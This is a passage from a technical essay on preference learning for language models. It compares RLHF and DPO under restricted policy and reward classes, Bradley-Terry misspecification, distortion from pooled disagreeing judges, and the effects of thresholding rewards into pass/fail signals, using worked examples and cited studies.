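| Policies | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Both | 0.67 | 0.67 |

When only the policies are restricted, RLHF has the right rewards and can find the best allowed policy, which gives nearly all the probability to one of the good responses. Raising the probability of response 1 relative to response 3 lowers that of response 2 by the same factor, so DPO's implied reward predicts comparisons between 1 and 3 better but those between 2 and 3 worse. It also predicts that response 1 usually beats response 2, when each wins half the time. The likelihood is therefore highest at the reference policy, so DPO stays there and produces the bad response a third of the time, however small β is.

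By the same reasoning, when only the rewards are restricted, the best-fitting reward model gives all three responses the same reward, so RLHF cannot improve the policy. DPO can express the true reward through its policy and finds the optimum.

When the reward and policy classes are restricted in the same way, RLHF and DPO give the same policy. If the restrictions differ, RLHF can do better than DPO even with a bad reward model. Suppose the policies are restricted as before, and the only available reward function gives the three responses 0.1, −0.1 and 0. Its comparisons of response 2 with the other two are wrong, but it moves the policy towards response 1, and RLHF reaches 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO.

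Developers can also run DPO online by repeatedly collecting comparisons of responses from the current policy. Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO does not always close the gap with RLHF when only the policy class is too small, even with a sampling scheme designed to make the DPO loss approximate the policy's value. Online DPO can beat both RLHF and ordinary DPO when the reward and policy classes have the same restriction, because the developer can fit the reward to the responses that the current policy produces.

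With a restricted policy class, DPO can also make a policy worse than it was before training. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) proves that DPO picks, from the rewards the policy class can imply, the one whose predicted win rates are closest to the true ones. The measure of closeness weights each pair of responses by how often it appears in the data, so if the class can't imply the true reward, the result depends on which pairs the developer compared.

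Their example has the same restricted policy class but rewards of 2, 3 and 1, so response 2 is best. The next table shows the calculation for β = 1.

| Policy | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 3 | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs compared equally often | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
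| DPO, nearly all comparisons between 1 and 2 | 19% | 51% | 31% | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true reward | 9% | 67% | 24% | 2.42 |

If most comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO raises the probability of response 1, which won most of them. Within this policy class, that is possible only by lowering the probability of response 2, the best of the three. The straight line fitted to the coupon data failed in a similar way, when a large effect in one group changed the treatment of another.

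RLHF with the true reward can't do worse than the reference policy. Keeping the reference policy incurs no penalty, so the best policy in the class must have an average reward at least as high. But this holds only if the reward model is right. A flexible reward model can learn about response 2 even from rare comparisons if it has unlimited data, but with limited data its estimate would be poor too.

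Gopalan and colleagues propose a remedy called AuxDPO. It adds an adjustable number to the implied reward of each response in the training data, to absorb the part of the true reward that the policy class can't express. A constraint limits these numbers to adjustments that would not change RLHF's solution, at least for policies close to the reference. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 language model on general preference data and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects. Accuracy rose from 25.4 per cent before training to 27.1 with DPO and 39.3 with AuxDPO. When they trained on part of the benchmark, DPO reached 46.6 per cent and AuxDPO 52.0. They did not test RLHF, so it is unclear how AuxDPO compares with a separate reward model.

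### Why a reward can be easier to learn than a policy

The case for learning decisions directly assumes that the decision is simpler than the score. For coupons this is true, because the best rule depends only on the sign of the net effect. For text it may be the other way round. A language model produces a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the right probability for the first token depends on everything that could follow. For a two-token response, Shi and colleagues' formula gives the first token a the score

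q(a) = β log E[exp(r(a, b)/β)],

where the average is over second tokens b drawn from the reference policy. The reward model only has to score finished responses, while the policy also has to capture how the reference policy would continue each unfinished one.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, use a maze as an example. Judging a route only requires checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but finding a route requires knowing which way to turn at every junction. They propose that RLHF succeeds because it first learns a simple reward and then searches only the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, whereas DPO has to search all policies, including many that are not optimal for any simple reward. Fitting the effect helped for a similar reason in the one-feature example by Hu, Kallus and Mao, where knowing the form of the effect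 ruled out most of the conclusions one might otherwise have drawn from the data.

They offer this to explain why two-stage methods usually do better in practice. That advantage is puzzling because they prove that RLHF and DPO give the same policy under ideal conditions if the reward and policy classes can express the same rewards. The second stage of RLHF also adds no information about human preferences, since the reward model is trained only on the same comparisons that DPO uses.

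Swamy and colleagues looked for the cause by training Pythia language models to summarise text, using either ordinary DPO or a two-stage version. Both methods used the same starting model, comparisons and optimiser. For the two-stage version, they generated 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the best and worst. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage version's win rate was 10 to 12 percentage points higher than ordinary DPO's, and the gap stayed roughly the same when they used less of the data.

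Generating summaries for nearly three times as many prompts barely helped, which counts against the idea that the second stage works by supplying more training examples. A reward model much smaller than the policy was almost as good as a full-sized one at picking the best of several summaries, which suggests that judging summaries is easier than writing them. Two further tests changed the task so that judging would no longer be easier. With two-word summaries, the two-stage version led by only about 1 point. It had no lead when the score was ROUGE-L, which measures how closely a summary matches the wording of a human-written one. To predict this score, a reward model would need the human-written summary, and a model that had that summary could copy it.

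These results support the explanation but do not prove it, because the changed tasks also had different labels and, in one case, much shorter outputs. The two-stage version also used DPO on fresh samples instead of the reinforcement learning algorithms common in RLHF.

Shi and colleagues prove that a simple reward can give RLHF an advantage even when both classes contain the truth. In their example, a response has two tokens, each with d features, but only k of the first token's features affect the reward. The error is the average squared mistake in the reward gaps between compared responses. After n comparisons, a method that looks for a reward with few relevant features has an error of order k log d / n. For DPO, no estimator can guarantee an error below order d/n once n is at least of order d², ignoring logarithmic factors. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log d is about 69, so DPO's error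 is about 14 times as large, ignoring constants.

DPO can't benefit from the reward's simplicity because its score for the first token also includes the value of what is likely to follow. That value can depend on all d features, even if the reward depends on only a few.

This advantage depends on a fast rate that requires searching over sets of relevant features, which is generally impractical when there are many features. A practical alternative that penalises large coefficients has a guaranteed error of order √(k log d / n). When n is at least d², this is no smaller than d/n, so the theorem does not establish an advantage for the practical method in the range where DPO's limit applies. Developers also don't usually train reward models to select a few relevant features, although a large network may favour simple functions without being explicitly trained to.

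An earlier analysis, *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024), found that the number of parameters matters too. It studies rewards that are linear in d_R features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear in d_P features, up to a constant for each prompt. It measures regret without subtracting the penalty. Apart from a term that reflects the influence of the reference policy, regret is of order √(d_R/n) for RLHF and d_P/(βn) for DPO. DPO's rate is faster at a fixed β, but a large β keeps the policy near the reference and a small one increases the error. The best trade-off sets β proportional to √(d_P/n), which gives regret of order √(d_P/n). RLHF therefore does better when the reward needs fewer parameters than the policy. With 100 reward features and 10,000 policy features, its bound is a tenth of DPO's.

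The comparison changes if the reward class does not contain the true reward. If the closest reward in the class is off by up to ε, Nika and colleagues' bound for RLHF grows by 2ε, and more data can't remove that increase. DPO's extra error can shrink with more data, provided the policy class contains the optimal policy and the developer reduces β at the right rate.

### Comparisons on language models

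Shi and colleagues tested their predictions on the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 Large, using an existing model's harmlessness scores as the true reward. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last layers. RLHF beat online DPO when only the policy was restricted, but online DPO did better when only the reward model was restricted. DPO also did better when both were restricted, which they attribute to the reward model being weaker than the policy. In another test, with 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implied reward when data were scarce.

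GPT-2 Large is small and old, but the same explanation may account for conflicting results on larger models. Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, but Shi and colleagues note that the reward model used was relatively weak. Ivison and colleagues found that PPO could beat DPO when it had a good reward model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports that in that comparison, switching from DPO to PPO improved performance by 2.5 per cent, while better preference data improved it by 8 per cent.

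*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) reports a controlled comparison across several model sizes, with about 240 training runs on Qwen 2.5 models using the same software. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 58.0 per cent with online reinforcement learning, 54.4 per cent with simple training on correct solutions, and 49.1 per cent with DPO. On harder problems from the MATH benchmark, the same models were within 0.54 percentage points of one another, so the large differences were limited to the kind of problem used in training.

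Li also trained 20 versions of DPO with different loss functions, and none was significantly better than the original. The ranking of methods changed with the size of the model. SimPO, a version without a reference policy, scored 10 points below DPO at 1.5 billion parameters but 2 points above it at 7 billion. These results are weak evidence about reward models fitted to human judgements, because the problems have answers that a program can check. Li did not run online reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter model, so it is also unclear whether online reinforcement learning would still beat DPO at that size.

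## What the preference loss is consistent for

RLHF fits its reward model, and DPO its policy, by minimising the same logistic loss on comparisons. Most of the results in the last section assume that judges choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. Under that assumption, a flexible enough score recovers the true reward from unlimited data. Without it, minimising the loss still predicts judges' preferences as accurately as possible if the fitted function can take any form. But reward models and DPO policies are both restricted in the form they can take, and accurate prediction does not guarantee good responses.

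### Predicting which response people prefer

Let η be the probability that a judge prefers response y to response y′ for prompt x. In *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) consider functions f(x, y, y′) that can give any number to any pair of responses, where a positive number predicts that y wins. The average logistic loss is lowest when f equals the log-odds log(η/(1 − η)), which is positive exactly when most judges prefer y. Minimising the loss therefore also maximises contextual preference accuracy, the share of judgements that the sign of f predicts correctly, with ties counting as half. So the loss is Fisher consistent for this accuracy.

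The calibration bound given earlier for logistic loss applies here too:

shortfall in accuracy ≤ √2 · √(excess loss).

To see why, let q be the win probability that f implies. If q and η are on opposite sides of one half, accuracy on that pair is below the maximum by |2η − 1|, which is at most 2|η − q|. The excess loss on the pair is the KL divergence between η and q, which is at least 2(η − q)². An excess loss of 0.0002 therefore guarantees accuracy within 2 percentage points of the maximum, while an excess of 0.02 guarantees only that it is within 20 points.

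The shortfall has the same form as the regret of a coupon policy, with 2η − 1 in place of the treatment effect. But |2η − 1| measures how much judges agree, not how much better one response is, so misranking a response that everybody finds slightly better adds more to the shortfall than misranking one that 60 per cent of people find far better. The shortfall is also averaged over the pairs in the data, which may not resemble the responses the trained policy generates.

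For DPO, f is the gap between the rewards that the policy implies for the two responses. It is positive exactly when

π(y|x)/π(y′|x) > π_ref(y|x)/π_ref(y′|x).

Accuracy therefore measures how often the trained policy gives the preferred response better odds than the reference policy does. Suppose training changes the probabilities for one prompt as follows.

| | Preferred response | Other response | Everything else |
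|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 1% | 60% | 39% |
| Trained policy | 0.9% | 30% | 69.1% |

The odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have nearly doubled, so this pair counts as a success. But the policy still produces the rejected response 33 times as often as the preferred one, and the preferred one has become rarer. Wills and colleagues warn that both can happen, and they do not treat accuracy as a full measure of quality. In this example, most of the probability has also moved to responses that no judge compared.

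### When no score fits the preferences

Reward models and DPO both predict preferences from differences between scores, and these differences have to cancel around any three responses:

f(A, B) + f(B, C) + f(C, A) = 0.

If f is the true log-odds, the left-hand side is the curl of the triple. Wills and colleagues define the triangle-curl as the average squared curl over random triples of responses, and prove that it is zero exactly when preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model.

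Preferences can have a consistent order and still fail this test. Suppose A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each with probability 0.9. The log-odds of 0.9 are log 9, or about 2.2. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of A beating C would be the sum of the log-odds for the other two pairs, or about 4.4, which is a probability of 0.988 rather than the 0.9 assumed here. The table shows the best Bradley-Terry fit to these preferences when judges compare all three pairs equally often, together with a second case.

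| | Case 1: true | Case 1: fitted | Case 2: true | Case 2: fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 90% | 84% | 55% | 37% |
| B beats C | 90% | 84% | 99% | 81% |
| A beats C | 90% | 96% | 55% | 73% |

In case 1, every fitted probability is wrong but the order is right, so accuracy is as high as it can be. The excess loss is 0.024, and at that level the calibration bound would allow accuracy to be as much as 22 percentage points below the maximum.

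In case 2, most judges prefer A to each of the others, but the fit ranks B first. It predicts 66.3 per cent of judgements correctly, while the order A, B, C would predict 69.7 per cent. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 would achieve this higher accuracy, but minimising the logistic loss leads to different scores. The loss is Fisher consistent for accuracy only when f is unrestricted. Convex surrogates failed in the same way when the firm restricted its scores to straight lines.

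Wills and colleagues show that the lowest achievable excess loss is at most the sum of two terms. The first depends on how well the network can approximate the best-fitting score, and it shrinks to zero as the network grows. The second is the triangle-curl divided by 24, which depends only on the preferences, so a larger network does not reduce it. If win probabilities stay away from 0 and 1, a positive triangle-curl also keeps the excess loss above some positive minimum, whatever the network.

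These bounds are loose. Suppose the two responses in each pair are drawn independently at random from A, B and C, with the preferences of case 1, and the model's win probabilities must stay between 3.6 and 96.4 per cent. The lowest excess is then 0.016, while the bounds place it between 0.0002 and 0.045. The triangle-curl is also a poor guide to whether the ranking is right, since it is positive in case 1, where the ranking is correct.

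This problem is separate from the one Gopalan and colleagues found, where preferences followed the Bradley-Terry model but the policy class was too small to express the reward. A bigger policy class would solve that one.

### How the fit ranks responses

B comes first in case 2 because it wins the largest share of its comparisons, 72 per cent compared with 55 per cent for A. This share is called the Borda score, after a voting rule that picks the option with the highest score. Siththaranjan and colleagues observed that Bradley-Terry rewards always rank responses by Borda score, and *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) builds on that observation. A flexible reward model therefore ranks responses by how often they beat the others they happened to be compared with.

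The developer chooses those opponents, and as the last section showed, this choice can change the result of DPO when the policy class is restricted. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that every Bradley-Terry fit weights pairs by how often they appear in the data, so the choice can change the result even when the scores are unrestricted. In case 2, if judges had the same preferences but compared B with C only a tenth as often as the other pairs, the fit would put A narrowly first.

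Pukdee and colleagues also give a condition under which the Bradley-Terry model is correct by construction. If, for each prompt, the winning and losing responses come independently from two distributions p₊ and p₋, the comparisons follow the model exactly, with reward

r(x, y) = log[p₊(y|x)/p₋(y|x)].

The reward may not measure quality even when the Bradley-Terry model is correct. For example, the model is correct if a developer takes all the winners from a strong language model and all the losers from a weak one, but the reward then measures how much more likely the strong model was to write a response. A response that the strong model writes four times as often as the weak one gets a reward of log 4, or 1.39, even if the only reason is a habit of phrasing.

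### Pooling people who disagree

Pooled preferences can depart from the Bradley-Terry model even if every judge follows it, because the average of different judges' logistic curves is generally not a logistic curve. Disagreement can also produce a cycle. If a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability two thirds. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three the same reward.

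Gölz and colleagues study how much average utility users lose because of this. In their model, each person gets a utility u between 0 and 1 from each response and prefers y to y′ with probability σ(b(u(y) − u(y′))), where a larger b means that people more reliably choose the response they like better. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility that the method achieves.

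Some distortion is unavoidable. Take b = 5, and suppose that a fifth of people get a utility of 1 from response A and nothing from B, while the rest get 0.1 from B and nothing from A. A's average utility is 0.2 and B's is 0.08. But A wins only 50.1 per cent of comparisons, because the logistic curve flattens out, so a utility gap ten times as large moves the win probability only about four times as far from one half. If there were many responses like B, and the group sizes made every contest exactly even, nobody could identify A from the comparisons. When each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about b/2, which is 2.5 when b = 5.

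Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues proposed in 2024, achieves this minimum. Without fitting a reward, it looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy within the permitted distance of the reference policy. RLHF has a higher worst-case distortion, which can grow exponentially in b when distance from the reference policy is limited. If that distance is unlimited, the worst case is at least about b for large b and never exceeds the square of the unavoidable minimum (the square is 6.4 for b = 5). DPO has the same distortion as RLHF under Gölz and colleagues' assumption that the policy class can represent any distribution.

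The exponential case depends on which pairs the judges see. Suppose nearly all comparisons involve a popular response C, which the reference policy almost never produces. No reward fits all the win rates, so the fitted reward is accurate for comparisons with C but can rank A and B in the wrong order. The trained policy has to stay close to the reference, so it cannot produce C often and chooses between A and B using the part of the reward that is wrong. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether RLHF performs this badly when the comparisons come from the reference policy's own responses, as they often do in practice.

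The amount of disagreement a reward model must handle also depends on its features. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies reward models that turn a response into a list of features and then score the features. It splits the excess loss exactly into an embedding loss, which comes from treating different responses as the same, and an agreement cost, which comes from preferences among distinguishable responses that no score can match.

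Their example is the cycle above, with two yes-or-no features, the first of which is the same for A and C. With only the first feature, A and C are indistinguishable. Their contests with B average out to even, so no preferences remain for the model to fit, and the whole excess loss of 0.057 is embedding loss. With both features, all three are distinguishable and the cycle remains, so the whole 0.057 is agreement cost.

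Dong and colleagues conclude that richer features can hurt as well as help. In tests on simulated data and on people's preferences among jokes and types of sushi, the total excess loss was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions. If the richer features include all the information in the simpler ones, a model can still compute any score it could compute before, so with unlimited data and an unrestricted scoring function, the lowest achievable total cannot rise. Their decomposition alone therefore does not explain the increase at higher dimensions, which must have another cause, such as estimation error or incomplete fitting.

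### A guarantee that can be empty

All these failures come from preferences that no score fits. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) proves a negative result that holds even when preferences are perfectly consistent. The paper looks for an H-consistency bound, which compares a model with the best model in its own class H instead of the best function of any kind. Such a bound would ensure that a model with close to the lowest loss in the class also has close to the lowest ranking error.

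They call a class of models equicontinuous if, for every ε > 0, some prompt has two responses whose scores differ by less than ε under every model in the class. They prove that if the class also contains a model that scores everything zero and, for any single pair of responses, models that rank the pair each way, then every bound of this kind is vacuous, guaranteeing only that the error rate is at most 100 per cent.

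The proof uses a single pair. Suppose the data consist of one prompt with two responses so similar that models in the class can separate their scores by at most 0.01, and judges always prefer the second. The lowest possible loss is then log(1 + e^(−0.01)), or about 0.688. A model that scores everything zero has a loss of log 2, or about 0.693, only 0.005 higher. But Mohri and Zhong count a tie as a prediction that the first response wins, so this model is always wrong. As the responses become more similar, its excess loss approaches zero while its error rate stays at 100 per cent. The result does not depend on the tie-breaking rule, since a model that very slightly favoured the first response would do just as badly.

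This is compatible with the √2 bound, which compares a model with the best of all functions. For this pair, an unrestricted function could bring the loss close to zero. The model's excess loss is therefore 0.69, large enough for the bound to allow any error rate.

The theorem implies less about practice than it may seem to. It shows that a model's excess loss over the best model in the class can be zero while its ranking error is high. Mohri and Zhong summarise it as if this were true of the loss itself, but every wrongly ranked pair has a loss of at least log 2, so the error rate is never more than the average loss divided by 0.693. This guarantee is of little use with human judgements. If 75 per cent of judges agree about every pair, even a perfect model has a loss of 0.56, and the guarantee allows an error rate of 81 per cent.

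It is also unclear whether language models are equicontinuous in this sense. Mohri and Zhong argue that language models qualify because they are continuous functions. But the definition requires some limit on the size of scores, since a model that ranks a pair correctly and can multiply its scores by any number can make the gap arbitrarily large. Another of their theorems assumes no such limit. It shows that on finitely many pairs with consistent preferences, a sufficiently flexible model can drive both the loss and the ranking error to zero.

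Their remedy is to add a margin to the loss. If every model in the class separated every pair by at least γ, the excess ranking error under DPO would be at most the excess loss divided by βγ. But no continuous model whose preference between two responses changes with the prompt can separate every pair by γ, because the gap has to pass through zero as the preference changes. They therefore subtract γ from the winner's lead in the loss, so that a pair has a low loss only if the winner is ahead by clearly more than γ. The resulting bound has an extra term for the class's inability to reach the margin. In the one-pair example with γ = 1 and β = 1, that term alone is 0.99, so the bound is almost as uninformative as before.

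A fixed margin also pushes the model to separate responses that mean the same thing. Structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO) avoids this by making the margin proportional to the difference in meaning between the two responses. Mohri and Zhong trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback, a large collection of AI-judged comparisons, and measured how often each method ranked test pairs correctly.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO (fixed margin) | SA-DPO |
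|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly different responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| Similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| Most similar fifth | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |

They also trained Qwen2.5 7B with SA-DPO and with DPO, and compared the answers using PairRM, a model that predicts which of two responses people would prefer. SA-DPO won 58.5 per cent of the time. If the comparison used 100 prompts, that would be less than two standard errors from an even split, but with 1,000 it would be clear evidence of a difference. PairRM is itself a fitted preference model, and the comparison did not include SimPO, so the result does not show whether adapting the margin improves responses more than a fixed margin.

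The ranking results favour SA-DPO but do little to confirm the theorem. The proof depends on pairs of nearly identical responses, for which SA-DPO requires almost no margin.

### When the link between reward and preference is unknown

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that responses have rewards and that the logistic function turns a reward gap into a win probability. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, keeps the first assumption and drops the second. The win probability becomes G(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where G can be any non-decreasing curve from 0 to 1. G is the same for every pair, but the developer does not know its shape.

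This is enough to explain case 1. If judges always recognised the better response but pressed the wrong button one time in ten, all three win probabilities would be 90 per cent, however large the gaps. No curve can explain case 2. A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, so A should beat C at least as often as B does, but A beats C only 55 per cent of the time and B beats C 99 per cent of the time. No curve can produce a cycle either, for the same reason.

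Kallus looks for the policy with the highest average reward within a fixed KL distance of the reference policy. Doubling every reward does not change which policy that is, so only the relative sizes of the gaps between rewards matter. These can be estimated from the data even if G is unknown, because gaps add up. Suppose one response beats a second 60 per cent of the time, the second beats a third 60 per cent of the time, and the first beats the third 70 per cent of the time. Then the gap for a 70 per cent win rate must be twice the gap for a 60 per cent win rate. With enough such triples, the data determine the rewards up to a scale and a constant for each prompt.

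If the policy class contains the best policy, the win probability depends on the two responses only through that policy's implied reward gap. Econometricians call this a single-index model, and Kallus adapts three of their methods for estimating one:

- Profiled SPO (PSPO) finds the non-decreasing curve that best fits the comparisons for each candidate policy, then picks the policy with the highest likelihood. It converges to the best policy, but he proves no rate.
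- Orthogonalised SPO (OSPO) estimates the win rate at each size of gap by a separate regression. Errors in this curve have only a second-order effect on the policy, much as errors in the outcome models do with doubly robust scores. The method cannot tell a reward from its negative, so the analyst checks the sign afterwards.
- Ranking SPO (RSPO) compares comparisons. It puts each pair in a random order and looks for a policy whose implied gap in favour of the second response is larger when that response won than when it lost. It needs no estimate of the curve but can learn much more slowly.

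In one of his examples, the policy error shrinks like n^(−1/4) for OSPO and n^(−1/12) for RSPO. Halving the error takes 16 times as much data with OSPO and 4,096 times as much with RSPO.

The practical version of RSPO replaces its step function with a logistic loss. If sᵢ is the winner's implied reward minus the loser's in comparison i, DPO sums log(1 + exp(−sᵢ)) over comparisons, while this version sums log(1 + exp(−sᵢ − sⱼ)) over pairs of comparisons. It is easy to run, but like DPO it uses a surrogate loss, so the guarantee for RSPO does not directly apply to it.

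Kallus tested the methods on simulated preferences with ten possible responses per prompt, 1,000 comparisons and 1,000 repetitions. He varied the link from logistic to a curve on which a response better by 0.5 wins only 51 per cent of the time, one better by 1.5 wins 75 per cent and one better by 2.5 wins 99 per cent. With a logistic link, all the methods did well. As the link moved away from logistic, DPO got worse, and the practical version of RSPO also got worse, but more slowly. PSPO did less well overall but changed little, and OSPO was best throughout.

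Kallus then trained Qwen3 0.6B, a small language model, on comparisons for 5,000 prompts, with a reward model supplying the true rewards. DPO again did worse as the link became less logistic. RSPO was the most stable of the new methods, while OSPO and PSPO gave noisier results. He ran only four repetitions and advises reading the results qualitatively. Because he chose the links himself, the tests show that a wrong link can hurt DPO, but they don't show whether real judges depart from the logistic curve enough for it to matter.

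A single curve for every pair is still a strong assumption, since some comparisons are harder to judge than others. Suppose the developer knows only that the better response wins more than half the time. The comparisons then show which response in each pair is better but not by how much, and Kallus notes that this is generally not enough to identify the best policy unless the reward has a simple form, such as a linear function. For example, rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0 put three responses in the same order as rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0. With β = 0.5 and a uniform reference policy, the best policy produces the second response 42 per cent of the time under the first set of rewards and 13 per cent under the second. A reward model with perfect contextual preference accuracy could assign either set of rewards.

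## Turning scores into pass or fail

When a firm thresholds an estimated effect to decide who gets a coupon, it can discard the size of the effect, because no later step uses it. In AI development, however, the pass or fail result is often used to train another model. A program checks whether a mathematical answer is right, or a developer sets a pass mark on a graded score, and a language model learns from the results. The language model may have to weigh one mistake against another, and the threshold has removed the information it needs to do so.

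### Labels without weights

Suppose a firm has estimated a coupon's effect well but wants a simpler rule for its staff. It labels each customer "treat" or "do not treat" by the sign of the effect and trains the simpler rule on these labels. The customers fall into three equally large groups, with effects of −1, −1 and 5, and the rule must treat everyone or nobody. Two thirds of the labels are "do not treat", so the rule that matches the most labels treats nobody, even though treating everyone would gain an average of (5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1 per customer.

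Weighted classification fixes this by weighting each label by the size of the effect, which gives 5 in favour of treatment and 2 against. But the label is the sign of the effect and the weight is its size, so a firm that keeps both can recover the score from them.

A rule that could decide separately for each group would not need the weights if the labels came from average effects. Labels based on individual outcomes can produce wrong decisions even with such a rule. In the earlier example of a coupon that loses a little on nine customers in ten and gains a lot on the tenth, most labels would be "do not treat", although the firm should treat everyone.

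### What a pass mark rewards

A similar reversal can happen with rewards. Suppose a language model can answer in one of two styles. Style A responses always score 0.6. Style B responses score 1.0 or 0.1 with equal probability, for an average of 0.55, and the model can't control which score it gets. Training on the average score favours A. Now suppose a response passes if its score exceeds a pass mark.

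| Pass mark | A passes | B passes | Better style |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | 50% | A |
| 0.7 | 0% | 50% | B |

*Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Ramasubramanian, Arora and colleagues, 2026) uses an identity that explains the reversal. For scores between 0 and 1, the average score equals the probability of passing, averaged over all possible pass marks. Style A leads by 50 percentage points for marks between 0.1 and 0.6, and B leads by 50 points for marks between 0.6 and 1. The first range is longer by 0.1, so A's average is higher by 0.05. With a single pass mark, only the difference at that mark counts, so B can win despite its lower average.

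Whether that is a mistake depends on the task. If a response below 0.7 is useless, like a program that doesn't run, the pass rate is the right target and the average is misleading. B is also better if the developer will generate several responses and keep the best. With two attempts, B's expected best score is 0.775, while A's is still 0.6. Ramasubramanian and colleagues designed their training method, TailRL, for this use. It maximises the logarithm of the probability of passing, averaged over all pass marks. The logarithm gives more weight to marks the model seldom reaches.

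### The optimum under a pass/fail reward

The solution to the KL-penalised problem, given earlier, takes a simple form when the reward v(y) is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. Let p be the probability that the reference policy passes on a given prompt. Then

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(v(y)/β) / (1 − p + p·exp(1/β)).

The probability of each passing response rises by a factor of exp(1/β) relative to that of each failing one, so the odds of passing rise by the same factor. As β goes to zero, the probability of failing goes to zero and the probability of each passing response tends to π_ref(y|x)/p, which is the reference policy conditioned on passing. In *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, Dymetman (2026) calls this the filtered model and proves that it is the closest to the reference in KL divergence of all policies that always pass.

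The next table compares this with a graded reward for a prompt with four possible responses and a pass mark of 0.7.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 | Response 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Reference policy | 30% | 40% | 25% | 5% |
| Graded reward, β = 0.1 | 0% | 8% | 37% | 55% |
| Graded reward, β → 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Pass/fail reward, β = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 83% | 17% |
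| Pass/fail reward, β → 0 | 0% | 0% | 83% | 17% |

The pass/fail reward is the same for all responses on the same side of the mark, whatever their scores. Response 3 stays five times as common as response 4, as in the reference policy, however small β is. Response 2 gets the same reward as response 1, even though it is better. If every response to a prompt fails, the reward has no effect on the policy for that prompt.

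The same β also has different effects on easy and hard prompts. To reach a pass rate of 90 per cent, β must be about 0.46 if the reference policy passes half the time, and 0.23 if it passes a tenth of the time. If the reference policy passes only 1 per cent of the time, a β of 0.23 raises the pass rate to only 44 per cent. Dymetman therefore suggests choosing a target pass rate and calculating β from it.

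### Which changes to a score are harmless

Thresholding is one way to transform a score. Whether a transformation changes the best policy depends on how the developer uses the score.

| Use of the score | Transformations that never change the optimum |
|---|---|
| Choose one response whose score is certain | Any strictly increasing function |
| Maximise the average score | Multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant |
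| Maximise the average score minus a KL penalty with fixed β | Adding a constant, which may differ between prompts |

In the first case only the order of the scores matters, but in the second, applying an increasing function to the scores can reverse the choice. Squaring the scores in the earlier example gives A an average of 0.36 and B an average of 0.505, so B becomes the better style. One can construct a similar pair of options for any function that is not a straight line, by choosing scores around a bend.

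In the third case, the optimal policy depends on the differences between rewards for the same prompt, divided by β, so a harmless transformation must preserve those differences. Doubling the rewards is harmless only if the developer fixes the permitted KL distance instead of β, as Kallus does.

A pass mark does not satisfy even the first row, because if several responses pass, they are tied and the result does not show which is best.

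A fixed pass mark is also unreliable for Bradley-Terry rewards, because comparisons between responses to the same prompt don't determine the constant added to all of that prompt's rewards. A reward of 2 may therefore be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. The pass mark has to be relative, for example to the reward of a particular response to the same prompt.

### Is the right order enough?

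Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly. They say that an increasing transformation of the true reward may change the predicted preference probabilities but won't change the result of optimisation. They propose replacing the Bradley-Terry model with an ordinary classifier that predicts, for each response separately, whether it won its comparison.

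The claim is correct for the uses they name, such as generating many responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. It is false for KL-penalised training with a fixed β. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which one response beats a good reference response 99 per cent of the time and another beats it 99.9 per cent of the time. People would hardly notice the difference, but the second response's Bradley-Terry reward is higher by 2.3, so with β = 1, training multiplies its probability relative to the first by about ten. If the reward were instead the logarithm of the win probability, the order would be the same, but the factor would be only about 1.01 (0.999/0.99).

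Sun and colleagues ran more than 12,000 experiments with six base models and two main datasets. The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley-Terry models, except when fewer than about 10 per cent of the labels were wrong. The researchers evaluated each reward model by using it to choose the best of 500 responses, because training a language model for every experiment would have taken too much computation. This test uses only the order of the rewards. The results therefore support using classifiers to select responses, but they don't show which rewards would work better for training a language model.

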